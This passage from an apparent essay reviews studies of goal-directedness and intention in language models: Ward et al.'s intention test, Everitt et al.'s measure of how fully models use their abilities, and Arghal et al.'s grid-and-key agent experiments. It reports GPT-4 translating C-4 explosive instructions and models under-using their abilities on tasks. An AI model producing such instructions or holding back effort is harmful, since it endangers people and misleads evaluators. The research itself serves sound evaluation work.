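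The test is also harder to apply to language models because experimenters usually deliver the outcome by changing the prompt. A language model acts by producing text, so an action goal for it would be to produce certain text, regardless of what that text causes. If GPT-4 had wanted only to write appropriate replies and didn't care what happened to the patient, it would still have changed its advice, because a different reply is appropriate once an ambulance is coming.

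Ward and colleagues found a case where their method seems to give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have realised at first what the instructions were for, or that mentioning C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On the first explanation, it didn't intend to teach him, but on the second it may have. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

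### Later measures of goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of the goal it has been given. They compare the model's actual result *R* with the result *R*\* that it could have achieved by using its abilities fully, and with the result *R*₀ of acting at random:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀)/(R\* − R₀)

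Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model builds a tower 17 cm high when it could have built one 18 cm high, and that stacking blocks at random would produce 15 cm. The model gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random stacking, so its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, so the measure separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic several tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were inaccurate. The researchers estimated each model's ability by asking it only to find the height of a block, then checked whether it measured as carefully when building the tower. Every model took significantly fewer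 measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

A high score doesn't show whether the model's goal was a tall tower or the commands that a good builder would produce, since either goal could lead to the same score. Low scores are ambiguous too. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, so a model that takes too few measurements could be pursuing the goal of a short output. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

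Everitt and colleagues also had the models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height, to see whether the models gave up or tried again. This resembles the blocked-outcome test. A model might rebuild because it expects the tower to stand next time, or because it tends to keep stacking. In the measuring task, some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, so counting measurements doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

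Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a free-delivery test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move around a grid, one step at a time, towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in all 100 runs. In another, they removed the door but left the key. If we treat an open route as the outcome the key normally provides, the model now had that outcome without needing the key, although the researchers don't describe the experiment this way.

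The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. So the model usually treated the key as a means, but was sometimes attracted to it even when it served no purpose. In a third version, one of two equally short routes passed through a useless key, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time. We might expect 50% from a model that was indifferent to the key, but the researchers don't report how often it took the same route when there was no key.

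Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, its detours would come from something more like a habit than a desire to have keys. We could test this by making the key take more steps to reach. If the model took long detours to reach useless keys, a tendency to move towards nearby ones would be a less likely explanation.

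The researchers also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Examining internal activity is useful because behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish these causes.

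The model's internal activity also changed as it reasoned. The accuracy of the reconstruction fell from about 75% to 60%, while a separate network's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. This need not mean that the model stopped wanting to reach the square and began wanting to make a move. A person who has worked out a route also pays more attention to the next turn than to the map, but she still wants to arrive. Nor does representing the goal square show that the model wants to reach it, since a model that wanted only to print the right moves would also need to represent the square to work out which moves were right.

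None of these studies shows whether a model aims at a state of the world or only at producing certain outputs. A better experiment would change the world without changing the request. Suppose we ask an agent to repair a program that has already been repaired, which it can discover only by running the program. An agent that wants the program to work should leave it alone after checking, while one that wants to write a repair should write one anyway. We could then give the agent a faulty program and prevent its changes from being saved. If it checks the program afterwards, finds the fault and tries another way to fix it, it wanted more than to produce the text of a repair. It might still want to make the repair itself, so we should also let it choose between doing the work and leaving it to an equally reliable program.
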